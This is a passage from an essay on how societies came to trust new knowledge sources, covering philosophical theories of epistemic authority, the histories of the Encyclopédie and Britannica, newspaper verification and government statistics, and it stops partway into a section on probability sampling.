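# How societies decided which new sources of knowledge to trust, and what the record implies for AI

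## What it means to give a source authority, and to deserve it

A source has epistemic authority in a domain when people treat what it says as a strong reason to believe it. Patients give this authority to doctors on illness, drivers give it to maps, and readers have given it to encyclopedias on almost everything. Philosophers study it in social epistemology, which is concerned with how people find the truth through other people and institutions. Since the eighteenth century, people have had to decide whether to believe printed encyclopedias, official statistics, credit scores, scientific evidence in court, search engines, Wikipedia and AI systems without being able to check the contents. They trusted several of these sources when the sources did not deserve it, or took years to start trusting them after they did.

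### Authority, expertise, popularity and legal power

Much of the current debate goes back to the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who took a theory of political authority from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and applied it to belief. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that people are justified in treating someone as an authority if they judge, conscientiously, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out themselves. She allows that a satellite navigation system can also qualify as an authority, though she thinks trust between people adds something that a device lacks.

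That account rests on the believer's own judgement, which may be mistaken. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, therefore distinguishes believed authority from actual authority. On a purely belief-based definition, a source is an authority for me if I believe it is in a substantially better position than I am to get at the truth in some domain at some time. A *de facto* authority is in that position, whatever I believe. A recognised authority is in that position and I believe that it is. The advantage must be substantial because nobody would normally call a source that is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

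Granted authority is the authority that people or institutions give a source, whether or not it is reliable. Deserved authority is justified by the source being more reliable in the domain than those who rely on it. A source can have both kinds of authority or only one.

| | Deserved | Not deserved |
|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | Astronomers' eclipse tables, which the public believes and which come true | Physicians who bled fever patients for centuries, with the patients' full confidence |
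| **Not granted** | Ignaz Semmelweis, whose evidence for hand-washing on maternity wards many doctors of his time rejected | A newspaper horoscope that people read for amusement |

Philosophers still disagree about whether granted or deserved authority makes someone an expert. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, disputes a proposal by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik that nobody has expert authority unless the public appraises them as an expert. The proposal fits granted authority well, but as an account of deserved authority it implies that Semmelweis deserved none until his colleagues accepted his findings.

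Expertise differs from authority. The social epistemologist Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. In *Experts* (2001), he adds that an expert must meet some absolute standard, not just know more than a badly misinformed public. A person can be an authority without meeting such a standard. Jäger borrows the example of a grandmother who explains to a child how fish breathe. She is not an ichthyologist, but she is an authority for that child. Some experts, meanwhile, do not serve as authorities because they cannot or will not explain anything to outsiders.

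Many people may use or like a popular source without believing much of it. Legal power differs more deeply from the authority of a source of knowledge. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, gives the example of a law that orders everyone to drive on the left. Drivers had no particular reason to keep left before the law, but now they have an excellent one. A source of knowledge cannot create reasons in this way. If a doctor has no good grounds for a diagnosis, a patient who believes it has none either. A government can order officials to act on a figure, but the order does not make the figure more accurate.

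### Judging the source instead of the answer

People most need authorities on subjects they know little about. Because they cannot judge the answers, they have to judge the source, without the knowledge that would make this easy. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones, and he lists five sources of evidence a layperson can use to judge that.

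Laypeople can judge an expert partly by the expert's arguments. They cannot tell whether most of the premises, which Goldman calls esoteric, are true, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first probably knows more. However, practised debaters and coached witnesses also give quick, smooth answers, and Goldman regards this kind of inference as delicate.

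Goldman argues that the weight of agreement among experts depends on how the agreement arose. If a guru has a thousand disciples who believe whatever the guru believes, counting the disciples adds nothing. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An expert who checks a colleague's reasons for flaws and finds none meets this condition, even without working in isolation. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound once the relevant likelihoods are known, but a layperson seldom knows them, and experts in one field have often learned from the same few teachers.

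Credentials and ratings by other experts come third on Goldman's list. A degree or licence records the judgement of a field's established members that the holder is competent, so it can be no more reliable than the field. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do not significantly outperform novices, or even chance, and are prone to much the same biases. This evidence concerns uncertain judgements, so it gives no reason to doubt an astronomer's tables. But it does mean that a certificate alone cannot show whether experts in the holder's field judge better than novices.

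A source's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Knowing the sponsor is therefore useful, although the gap does not prove that any given report is wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Checking interests fails when both sides have something to gain. It also fails when a whole discipline shares a bias, and this is harder to notice because every additional expert the layperson consults has the same bias.

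Goldman thinks the best evidence may be a source's track record, meaning how its past answers compare with what turned out to be true. He argues that laypeople can use a track record even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a question can be beyond them at one time and easy at another. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right must have some knowledge that others lack, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is a poor explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine from all those available. Once laypeople have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train and recommend.

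But track records are scarce. A juror cannot compile one for each expert witness during a trial, and for some questions no outcome ever shows whether a source was right.

People who look things up rarely apply any of these tests with care. *Knowledge, Democracy, and the Internet* (Mößner and Kitcher, 2017) describes them as relying on "markers", properties they have learned to associate with reliability, such as a hospital's name on a website. Markers can lead people to unreliable sources or make them miss reliable ones. Sometimes people cannot apply markers at all, or they find a good source but cannot understand it. Much of what people call trust in a source is trust in its markers, so the authority they give a source can differ from the authority it deserves.

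### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the source has passed. How far should its answer count against what the reader already thinks?

Zagzebski argues that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them, a view called preemption. The person still remembers those reasons but stops using them to decide that question. Zagzebski compares this to a driver at a red light, who stops because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being late or the price of a ticket.

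The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose I know that in some range of cases I err more often than the authority does, but I still form my own view and only give the authority's view extra weight. When this leads me to the authority's answer, I err as rarely as it does. When I overrule it, I err at my own higher rate. So I can do as well as the authority only by deferring every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to pick green always and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses do not track the sequence.

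The most persistent critic, Jennifer Lackey, imagines in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) a churchgoer whose pastor, her accepted authority on morals, declares that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject this claim. Zagzebski had considered a similar case, a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and replied that the patient would simply stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can do this only by comparing the prescription with what she already knows, which means weighing the physician's word against her own reasons. Weighing also seems unavoidable when two authorities contradict each other. Lackey adds that the track-record argument supports following the authority, which a person can do while keeping her own reasons, so long as the authority's word outweighs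 them. And someone who follows the authority except when she knows it to be wrong will do better than someone who always follows it.

Jäger's objections start from the fact that authorities are not omniscient. A layperson may know something relevant that the expert never considered, such as a symptom the doctor did not ask about, and preemption requires the layperson to set it aside. Oddly, preemption also requires a layperson with good reasons for a true belief to stop relying on them after learning that an expert shares the belief. Jäger's earlier article *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts this "Hobbesian" approach with a "Socratic" one, in which a good authority helps people assess their own reasons. Teachers mostly want their pupils to find out where they went wrong, which pupils cannot do if they have set their reasoning aside.

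Defenders have since narrowed the view. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, holds that laypeople should set aside only their own reasons within the expert's field. They can still use logic, the opinions of other experts and facts from other fields to reject many absurd pronouncements, though not all. Grundmann accepts this limit because some truths sound absurd to the untrained. For example, if a rope that fits tightly round the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people would expect almost no gap.

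Lackey replies to these newer versions in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, which concerns authorities who exploit the people deferring to them. Hexsel answers that a limited form of preemption, which still permits disagreement in a small range of cases, leaves nobody at the mercy of such authorities.

The alternative is the total evidence view, on which a person should weigh an authority's answer as one strong reason among others. The name comes from Thomas Kelly's work on disagreement between equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* summarises his view as the claim that what a person should believe depends on all their evidence, including the fact that someone disagrees. Lackey's version treats experts as advisers. Jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then decide on all the evidence, and they would have little to decide if experts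 had preemptive authority. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) extends the dispute to AI systems.

Weighing can also go wrong, because if the doctor has already taken my symptom into account, adding it to the diagnosis counts it twice. Lackey's earlier paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both always adding one's own evidence to an authority's judgment and always replacing it with that judgment.

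### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much the two views differ. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a reader 70%, whichever answer is true. Both answers are equally likely at the outset. The source's and reader's errors are independent, so the reader is no more likely to be wrong when the source is wrong. The expected results for 100 questions are as follows.

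| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Reader wrong** | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the source is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. They agree on 66 and are right on 63, or about 95%.

A reader who preempts always adopts the source's answer, with 90% confidence. A reader who weighs also ends up with the source's answer every time, because 79% is still well above even odds, so both score 90 out of 100. A stubborn reader who overrules the source in a random half of their disagreements scores 80, which illustrates Raz's argument.

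Weighing and preempting lead to different levels of confidence. Suppose a patient wants to be at least 85% sure before agreeing to an operation. If she weighs, she will go ahead when her own judgement matches the doctor's and get a second opinion when it doesn't. If she preempts, she will go ahead in both cases. The two policies also give different answers when the reader is unusually well placed to judge, as with a question about her own street, where she is right 95% of the time. When she and the source disagree, the source is right only about 32% of the time, so she should keep her view. Weighing is therefore the better policy for a reader who knows how good her own evidence is, but a reader who wrongly thinks she is this well placed on every question would do better to preempt.

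Now suppose the source and the reader share some errors, perhaps because the reader learned the subject from a book that the source also relies on. The source is still right 90% of the time and the reader 70%, but the reader now agrees with the source on 75% of questions, whether the source is right or wrong. Out of 100 questions, they are both right on 67.5 and both wrong on 7.5, so they are right 90% of the time when they agree. The source is right that often on its own, so their agreement adds nothing, as Goldman's test implies. If the reader shares all of the source's errors, they are right only 87.5% of the time when they agree, and the source is always right when they disagree.

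The same thing happens between sources. When two independent sources, each 90% reliable, give the same answer, that answer is right almost 99% of the time. If one copied the other, it is right 90% of the time.

### Three kinds of contested question

All these figures are valid only if somebody can count right answers, which depends on the question. A contested question is one on which informed people or organised groups disagree about the evidence, values or both.

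Some contested questions are about checkable facts. Astronomers may disagree about whether a comet will be visible to the naked eye next month, but when the month comes, anyone can go outside and look. On such questions, a source can build a track record that laypeople can judge, so they have some chance of granting authority to the sources that deserve it.

On other questions, the evidence itself is in dispute. Economists have long disagreed about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, if any, and no single observation will settle it. Goldman distinguishes primary questions, here whether jobs disappear, from secondary questions about what studies exist, what they found and how leading researchers assess them. A source can answer the secondary questions very well even when nobody knows whether it is right on the primary one. A reader can then reasonably rely on its account of the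 dispute while being less confident in its verdict.

Experts are even harder to identify where people dispute values. Lackey, following the philosopher Sarah McGrath, notes that identifying an expert requires an independent check that is not itself controversial, and that no such check exists for moral expertise. Two people who disagree about abortion will usually also disagree about who has good moral judgement. Zagzebski still thinks a person can justifiably take a moral belief on authority, though she accepts that moral understanding cannot be gained that way. Lackey suggests looking for advisers, since people can often tell who explains the considerations clearly and listens well without knowing who is right. Those qualities are a good reason to consult someone, but not a reason to adopt their conclusion.

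Many practical questions mix facts and values, and the values are easy to overlook. Mößner and Kitcher observe that even a comparison of cure rates between Western medicine and its rivals may leave out things that some people value more than recovery. Similarly, whether a vaccine is safe enough for a child depends on how often it causes serious side effects and how much risk is acceptable. Trials and monitoring can estimate only the first. A source may therefore deserve authority on the rate of side effects but not on the acceptable risk, even when it states both in one sentence.

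## Printed encyclopedias and newspapers, 1728 to the 1960s

Buyers of an eighteenth-century encyclopedia could check very little of it, since few owned another book on the anatomy of the ear or the workings of a stocking frame. They had to judge it by who had written the articles, who published them, how many other people had paid for the work, and whether the publisher corrected it in later editions.

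The London writer Ephraim Chambers published his *Cyclopaedia*, the model for many later encyclopedias, in two volumes in 1728. Alphabetical order scatters a subject across the volumes, so Chambers linked related articles with many cross-references. These also let readers compare two articles on the same point. This was a weak check, because a compiler who makes a mistake in one article may well repeat it in the other.

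### Diderot's *Encyclopédie*

In 1745 the Paris printer André Le Breton invited subscriptions for a French translation of Chambers, promising five volumes by the end of 1748. He then fell out with his translator, John Mills, and beat him with a cane. After another editor left, Le Breton and three partners hired the philosopher Denis Diderot and the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert in 1747. They turned the translation into a new work, the *Encyclopédie*, with 17 volumes of text and 11 of plates. The first volume came out in 1751 and the last in 1772.

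More than 140 people wrote for the Encyclopédie, which was the first encyclopedia to credit its contributors systematically. Regular contributors signed with a letter, such as O for d'Alembert and L for the anatomist Pierre Tarin. The editors mostly recruited people for what they knew. Claude Bourgelat, who had written two books on horses, covered riding and farriery, and Le Breton himself wrote about printer's ink. A reader unsure whether to believe an article on anatomy could find out who Tarin was, which is a simple form of Goldman's test of credentials.

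A signature did not always make an article reliable, though. Contributors copied heavily from Chambers and from a Jesuit dictionary, the *Dictionnaire de Trévoux*, often without acknowledgement, so when the *Encyclopédie* agreed with these older works, the agreement might add no evidence. Louis de Jaucourt wrote about a quarter of the articles, at a rate of some eight a day, on more subjects than anyone could be expert in, from medicine to geography. In 1764 Diderot discovered that Le Breton, who feared a crackdown, had been secretly censoring some of Diderot's articles. Diderot could be frank about the work's weaknesses. In the entry on a Brazilian plant called aguaxima, he complained that the description was useless to everyone, and explained that he had included it for readers who would rather find something silly than no article.

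Subscribers paid 980 livres for the first edition, most of which did not yet exist when they signed up. Their money made the work possible without a royal patron, but the publishers had to keep the subscribers' confidence for two decades. A long list of subscribers was also a sign that the work could be trusted, though it showed only that other people expected it to be good.

The authorities objected to the Encyclopédie's religion and politics. Irving Kristol, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1964, notes that its article on the stocking-knitting frame was ten times as long as the one on cathedrals, and that d'Alembert's chart of human knowledge had no room for divine revelation. The editors also used cross-references and satirical asides to criticise the abuses of the day. In 1752 the king's council suppressed the first two volumes, accusing the editors of undermining royal authority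 and encouraging irreligion. In 1759, after attacks by the pope, the Jesuits, their Jansenist rivals and the Parlement of Paris (the city's high court), the council revoked the work's licence to print. But Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, sympathised with the project and unofficially let the last ten volumes of text appear in 1765. Their title pages falsely gave the place of publication as Neuchâtel, outside France.

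Condemnation does not seem to have hurt the *Encyclopédie*'s standing. The historian J. M. Roberts, in a 1980 review for The New York Review of Books, thinks the scandal added to its repute and persecution secured its place of honour among progressives. One likely reason is that its enemies attacked it for impiety and sedition, which gave readers no grounds for doubting technical articles such as the one on stocking frames. The bans may have raised readers' trust in the work while making it less reliable, since more contributors left their articles unsigned after 1759 and fear of the authorities led Le Breton to tamper with the text.

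However, the bans do not deserve credit for the work's later sales. *The Encyclopedie Wars of Prerevolutionary France* (Darnton, 1973) reconstructs those sales from the papers of a Swiss publisher, the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel.

| Edition | Sets printed | Subscription price (livres) |
|---|---|---|
| First folio, 1751–72 | 4,225 | 980 |
| Geneva folio reprint, 1771–76 | 2,200 | 794 |
| Quarto, from 1777 | 8,011 | 384 |
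| Octavo, 1778–82 | about 6,000 | 231 |

France had at most 3,000 sets of the Encyclopédie in June 1775 and between 14,000 and 16,000 by 1789. Most of this growth came after the price had fallen by more than half and officials had begun to protect the work. In 1777 a new director of the book trade let the Paris publisher Charles Joseph Panckoucke import volumes without going through customs, the booksellers' guild or the censors. Panckoucke's Swiss printers used this exemption to hide forbidden books in the crates.

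Even the quarto cost as much as 960 loaves of bread, more than a year's supply for a labourer's family. Darnton found that its buyers in Besançon were mostly lawyers, officials, nobles, clergy and professional men, but he warns that nobody can know what they learned from it. Some may have learned very little. Roberts describes owning it as a sign of taste, and reports that Panckoucke heard of subscribers in Lyon who could not read. Sales are therefore better evidence that it was popular than that people trusted it.

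Joseph Duplain, the Lyon bookseller who ran the quarto edition, exploited buyers' reliance on edition labels and publishers' names. He had published the first sets under the name of a Genevan printer, Pellet, and their slipshod quality put some people off. For the next printing he changed the title page to "third edition" and named the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel as publisher, though it printed only one of the volumes. Readers who saw a new edition and a reputable publisher's name would naturally have expected a better text. But the priest who edited the quarto text ignored errors he should have corrected, according to Roberts, and slipped in pious writing of his own.

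### *Britannica* and its signed articles

The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* began in Edinburgh in 1768, in instalments at sixpence each. Some early entries were very short, such as the one on woman, which The Spectator's *Exploding the EB* (1964) quotes as "the female of man. See HOMO." The first editors did not want to imitate Diderot, whose work they considered blasphemous and subversive. Steinberg (1951) describes the French type of encyclopedia as a critical "dictionary" that the rising middle class used as a weapon. He contrasts it with the methodical "lexicon" of England and Germany, and places *Britannica* in that tradition.

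Publishers could correct mistakes in each new edition. To see how far *Britannica*'s editors did so, the historian Jim Clifford (2026), in *Encyclopædia Britannica 1771–1860*, compared the text of successive editions by computer. His program splits each version of an article into overlapping runs of three words, then estimates what fraction of all the distinct runs in either version appear in both. If each version has 100 distinct runs and they share 80, the score is 80 out of 120, or about 0.67. Clifford classes that as a revision, a score of 0.9 or more as a reprint, and a score below 0.2 as a rewritten article.

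Most articles were either reprints or rewrites, and few fell in between. A new edition could therefore contain a newly written article beside one unchanged for decades. The number of reprints does not show how many articles were wrong, since an old article may still be accurate. According to a company history, *Encyclopaedia Britannica Inc*, some critics dismissed the fifth edition of 1817 as little more than a reprint of the fourth. The publisher, Archibald Constable, then brought out a six-volume supplement, which established *Britannica* as the leading encyclopedia in English.

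The ninth edition (1875–89) had the most eminent contributors. Its editor, the biblical scholar William Robertson Smith, published long essays by leading authorities, including the biologist T. H. Huxley and the physicist Lord Kelvin. Other experts in the field would often have chosen the same people, so their signatures were better evidence than most that an article was reliable. But later discoveries could still prove an article wrong. The first volume contained pages of mathematics meant to prove that heavier-than-air machines could not fly, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. *The Times* of London began selling the encyclopaedia on instalments in 1898, when its oldest volume was 23 years old.

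American investors bought *Britannica* in 1901, as the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Encyclopaedia Britannica Inc* records, and published the eleventh edition in 1910–11. It had 29 volumes and about 40,000 entries, some of them by the best-known scholars of the day. Contributors signed with their initials, and a key in each volume gave their names. Readers could use the initials to find out who had written an article, but not when. The missing date, which mattered little in 1911, became much more important once later editors began to reprint the same articles.

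### Einbinder's audit

Harvey Einbinder, an American physicist, assumed like most people that *Britannica* was accurate until he looked up Galileo in the 1958 edition. There he read that Galileo had dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a story that the scholar Lane Cooper had discredited in 1935. Einbinder spent five years looking for more mistakes by comparing articles with recent scholarship and with earlier editions. He published his first results in magazines in 1960–61 and a 390-page book, *The Myth of the Britannica*, in 1964.

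Many of the faults came from age. Einbinder listed 666 articles in the 1963 edition that the editors had carried over from the ninth, tenth or eleventh editions, the newest of which was more than fifty years old. One article gave quill pens as the main use of feathers, and another said that camels store water in their humps. Franklin Roosevelt's biography stopped at his first term as president. Editors had also cut long articles to fit the space, sometimes badly.

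Other complaints by Einbinder are harder to assess than the one about the camel, because people can reasonably disagree about, for example, what a short biography should include. He thought biographers had made their subjects too respectable, praising Ulysses S. Grant and Edward VII and leaving out the sexual lives of writers and artists. He also objected to the lack of an article on Senator Joseph McCarthy, and found some of the science incomprehensible to general readers. The Spectator's reviewer, Hugh Gordon Porteus, made fun of him for wanting more medical detail about castrati.

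According to Kirkus Reviews, Robert M. Hutchins, the chairman of *Britannica*'s board, replied to Einbinder's early articles by saying that Einbinder had criticised "only 90" of about 42,000 entries. That is about 0.2%, but Einbinder had not certified the rest as correct, so the figure does not show how many were wrong. The 666 old articles, about 1.6% of the total, do not give an error rate either, since some may still have been sound and newer articles also contained mistakes. Einbinder had looked for faults. To estimate how common they were, he would have needed to choose articles without knowing their contents and have specialists review them. *Nature* did something closer to this in 2005, when it had experts review 42 pairs of science articles from *Britannica* and Wikipedia, though Britannica rejected the results as invalid.

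Einbinder did establish that *Britannica*'s system for staying up to date did not work well. The publisher had given up complete new editions for "continuous revision", in which editors changed some articles at each printing. Kristol explains that replacing everything at once would have cost too much. Contributors earned two cents a word, the same rate as in 1929, while a successful salesman could make $20,000 a year. Einbinder suggested that the editors date articles as well as sign them, which would have cost almost nothing and shown readers which articles were likely to be out of date.

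Kristol thought that Einbinder had proved his case but still expected *Britannica*'s profits to keep rising. Time's *Publishing* (1964) put *Britannica*'s sales at $125 million in 1963, up from $3 million in 1943, when the advertising executive William Benton took over. The Encyclopedia of Chicago gives a lower figure of about $75 million for the start of the 1960s, but even that is about 25 times the 1943 figure.

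How people bought the set explains much of this. Benton had 5,000 full-time salesmen going door to door, and the University of Chicago lent its name for a 3% royalty. An earlier article in Time's *Education* section counted 43 Nobel Prize winners among the contributors. A family could take in all this in one evening, whereas Einbinder had needed five years to collect his evidence. Families also had reasons to buy that had little to do with accuracy. WTTW's *250 Years of the Encyclopaedia Britannica* compares the set to a car or television as a 1950s status symbol, which showed that a household was educated and financially secure. Kristol thought people wanted "cultural first-aid" and cared more about having it in the house than about whether it was correct.

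Mistakes were also hard for owners to notice. Someone who looks up camels because they know nothing about them will not spot the error about humps, and will probably remember the encyclopedia as helpful. Such a reader never builds up a record of the source's errors. Sales did collapse thirty years later, but for a different reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britannica for Sale* reports a fall from 117,000 sets in 1990 to 51,000 in 1994, as electronic reference works were spreading.

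### How a newspaper can check for its readers

Newspaper readers, like encyclopedia readers, can seldom check what they read for themselves, but a daily paper has to win its readers back far more often. In *Institutions of Epistemic Vigilance*, the cognitive scientists Ákos Szegőfi and Christophe Heintz argue that this pressure can lead a newspaper to do its readers' checking for them. "Epistemic vigilance" is psychologists' term for people's ability to judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits with what they already know. It works well among acquaintances, where liars lose their reputation, but less well when hundreds of strangers supply the information.

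Szegőfi and Heintz illustrate the alternative with a news story about a businessman whom the police suspect of murdering his partner. A witness talks to the police, whose spokesperson tells a reporter. The reporter looks for camera footage and other witnesses, then writes a draft. An editor checks whether the draft is consistent and the evidence supports it, and the editor-in-chief decides whether to print it. At several points somebody with time and training judges the people and evidence behind the story, so readers need to judge only the newspaper.

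All this is expensive, but selling by subscription can make it worth paying for. Szegőfi and Heintz give the example of Adolph Ochs, who took over *The New York Times* in 1896 and promised reliable, nonpartisan news. Most of his competitors sold single copies through street hawkers, which rewarded the most exciting headline that morning. Ochs relied on subscribers, who have months to find out whether a paper's reports hold up and can cancel if they don't. That gives the publisher a reason to protect the paper's reputation even when a false story would sell more copies today. *Britannica*'s customers couldn't put the same pressure on its publisher, because they had usually committed to buying the whole set before they had used it.

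Ochs's circulation then rose, and competing publishers copied his method. They needed reporters whom readers would believe, so journalism schools opened to train them. Newsrooms also required reporters to interview several people and name their sources where possible. Reuters barred its reporters from joining political parties, and some papers separated journalists from business managers so strictly that the two groups could not share a lift. Editors wrote these rules down so that they could teach them to new staff and revise any that failed.

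There is some evidence that such routines can limit personal bias. Szegőfi and Heintz cite a 2001 study by Shoemaker and colleagues of how much space newspapers gave to bills in the US Congress. The amount of coverage depended on the newsroom's routine assessment of what was newsworthy, and had no significant relationship to the journalists' politics, voting or education. But the study concerns only one subject, and it didn't measure whether the articles were accurate.

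The arrangement also needed conditions that did not exist before the nineteenth century. Enough people had to be able to read. In England, 67% of men and 51% of women were literate in 1841, and about 97% of both were by the end of the century. Readers also had to be able to afford a paper, which became easier as governments cut newspaper taxes. While those taxes were falling, English circulation rose from 39 million copies in 1836 to 122 million in 1854. Publishers needed freedom to report on domestic politics, which censors had often forbidden. Steam presses, railways and the telegraph made it possible to produce and deliver fresh news every day. These changes also multiplied the number of papers, which gave readers more reason to want somebody to sort true reports from false ones.

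But the same conditions suited publishers who checked nothing. The American penny papers of the 1830s had cheap printing and eager readers, and one of them ran a series about bat-like people living on the Moon. In the 1890s, the papers of Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst mixed reporting with scaremongering, pseudoscience and faked interviews, and sold very well. Szegőfi and Heintz accept that checking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a newspaper's success, and that sensational papers survived alongside Ochs's. Their theory explains how a careful newspaper can stay in business, but it does not predict that careful newspapers will drive out the others.

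In 1898 Ochs cut the price of *The New York Times* to one cent, the same as its sensational rivals. Szegőfi and Heintz say the cut contributed to his success, so it is difficult to know how many of the new readers wanted reliability and how many simply wanted a cheap paper. Still, many people chose the more careful paper when it cost the same as the others.

The partisan press is harder for the theory to explain. A party newspaper can have loyal subscribers, a strong reputation and plenty of competition, and still mislead its readers for years. Subscribers can punish a paper only for errors they hear about, and they may hear about them mainly from rival papers they already distrust. Some will also take a paper's loyalty to their party as proof that it means well, one of the two things people look for in a source. They would then be more likely to cancel over an accurate report that hurt their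 side than over a false one that helped it. Ochs tried to avoid this by keeping his paper financially independent of parties and companies, but that could work only with readers who wanted accurate news more than support for their side.

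## How government statistics became believable, 1790 to 1994

Supporters of rival parties had to use the same census, even if they read different newspapers. Rulers had counted people and property for centuries, mainly to tax and conscript them, and often kept the totals to themselves. Sweden began compiling national population tables in 1749 and at first treated the results as a state secret. Governments had more reason to publish once the figures were used to settle arguments between groups that did not trust each other. The US Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to its population, so it also required a census every ten years. The first took place in 1790.

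Every state could gain seats in the House of Representatives by exaggerating its population in the census. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* that the count would still be fair, because the same figures would set each state's share of direct taxes, so a state that inflated its count would owe more tax. Congress also required census-takers to post their lists in two public places before sending them in, so neighbours could spot mistakes. But careful counting could not make the census neutral, because the Constitution's rule that an enslaved person counted as three-fifths of a free one was a political bargain.

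Conflict between employers and workers created a demand for other figures. In 1884 Congress founded what became the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect facts about wages, hours and living conditions. The Bureau traces its cost-of-living index to a study of family spending and shop prices in 1888–90. Politicians were then arguing over tariffs and a large budget surplus, and a figure was useful in such an argument only if both sides accepted it.

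### Porter's argument about weak officials

In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian Theodore Porter (2020) looks to business and government themselves to explain the appeal of quantification. He disagrees with the common assumption that governments took up numbers because numbers had worked so well in the natural sciences. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, he says that these methods arose within many kinds of institution, and never simply by imitating science.

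Porter argues that officials adopt fixed rules when they are weak and distrusted. An official whose judgement everyone respects can simply announce a decision, but one who faces powerful and suspicious outsiders needs a procedure that gives the same answer whoever carries it out. Porter and other historians call this reliance on rules mechanical objectivity.

He illustrates the difference by contrasting British actuaries with American army engineers. In 1853, after several life insurance companies had failed, a parliamentary committee wanted a rule for telling sound companies from unsound ones. Leading actuaries told the committee that no formula would work, because the answer depended on the skill and character of the person judging. The actuaries had the standing of gentlemen and professionals, and Parliament largely left the matter to them.

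The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours, could not rely on the kind of respect that British actuaries enjoyed. Railways objected to waterways that would take their freight, rival agencies wanted the same rivers, and members of Congress wanted projects in their own districts. A law of 1936 required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, and over the following decades the Corps wrote increasingly detailed rules for calculating both. Mathematical ability cannot explain the difference, since the actuaries were skilled mathematicians. But Congress may also have demanded a rule, when Parliament did not, because the Corps was spending public money and the actuaries worked for private companies.

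A fixed rule lets a suspicious outsider check that the engineers valued a tonne of freight the same way in Ohio and Oregon. But this consistency does not show that the value was right, since everyone who applies a bad rule correctly will get the same bad answer.

The main objection to such rules is that they hide choices about what to count. Suppose a dam would cost $10 million and save farmers and shippers $9 million. The ratio of benefits to costs is 0.9, so the dam fails. If the engineers also count $2 million for the pleasure of boating on the new lake, the ratio is 1.1 and the dam passes, though the arithmetic is correct both times. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) points out that the Corps' figures were negotiable in this way and its assessments changed with the politics. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, the Corps had to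 keep its reputation for impartiality while respecting the habits of Congress, and the limits of its method became obvious when an opponent as strong as the railways fought a project. In the rules' defence, an opponent who reads them can at least find the boating benefit and object to it, which nobody could do with an actuary's private judgement.

### Why a small sample can beat a huge one

Counting everyone is slow and expensive, so governments also needed a way to learn about a whole population from part of it. In probability sampling, people are chosen at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. If a share *p* of the population holds some opinion and *n* people are drawn at random, the typical error in the sample's figure is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an evenly divided population and a sample of 1,000, that is 1.6 percentage points, and about 95% of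 samples will be within 3.1 points of the truth. Halving the error takes a sample four times as large, but the size of the country has almost no effect on the error.

Many statisticians at first preferred to choose places that looked typical. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match, together, the national averages on seven characteristics. But the districts differed widely from the country on other characteristics. In a 1934 paper, Jerzy Neyman used this failure to argue for random selection, which does not require anyone to know in advance what "typical" means. Random selection is also mechanical in Porter's sense, because it takes the choice away from the official.

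The formula measures only the error due to chance in drawing the sample. A larger sample does not reduce the errors that arise when the list leaves people out or when some people on it do not reply. The best-known demonstration came in the US presidential election of 1936, between Franklin Roosevelt and the Republican Alf Landon.

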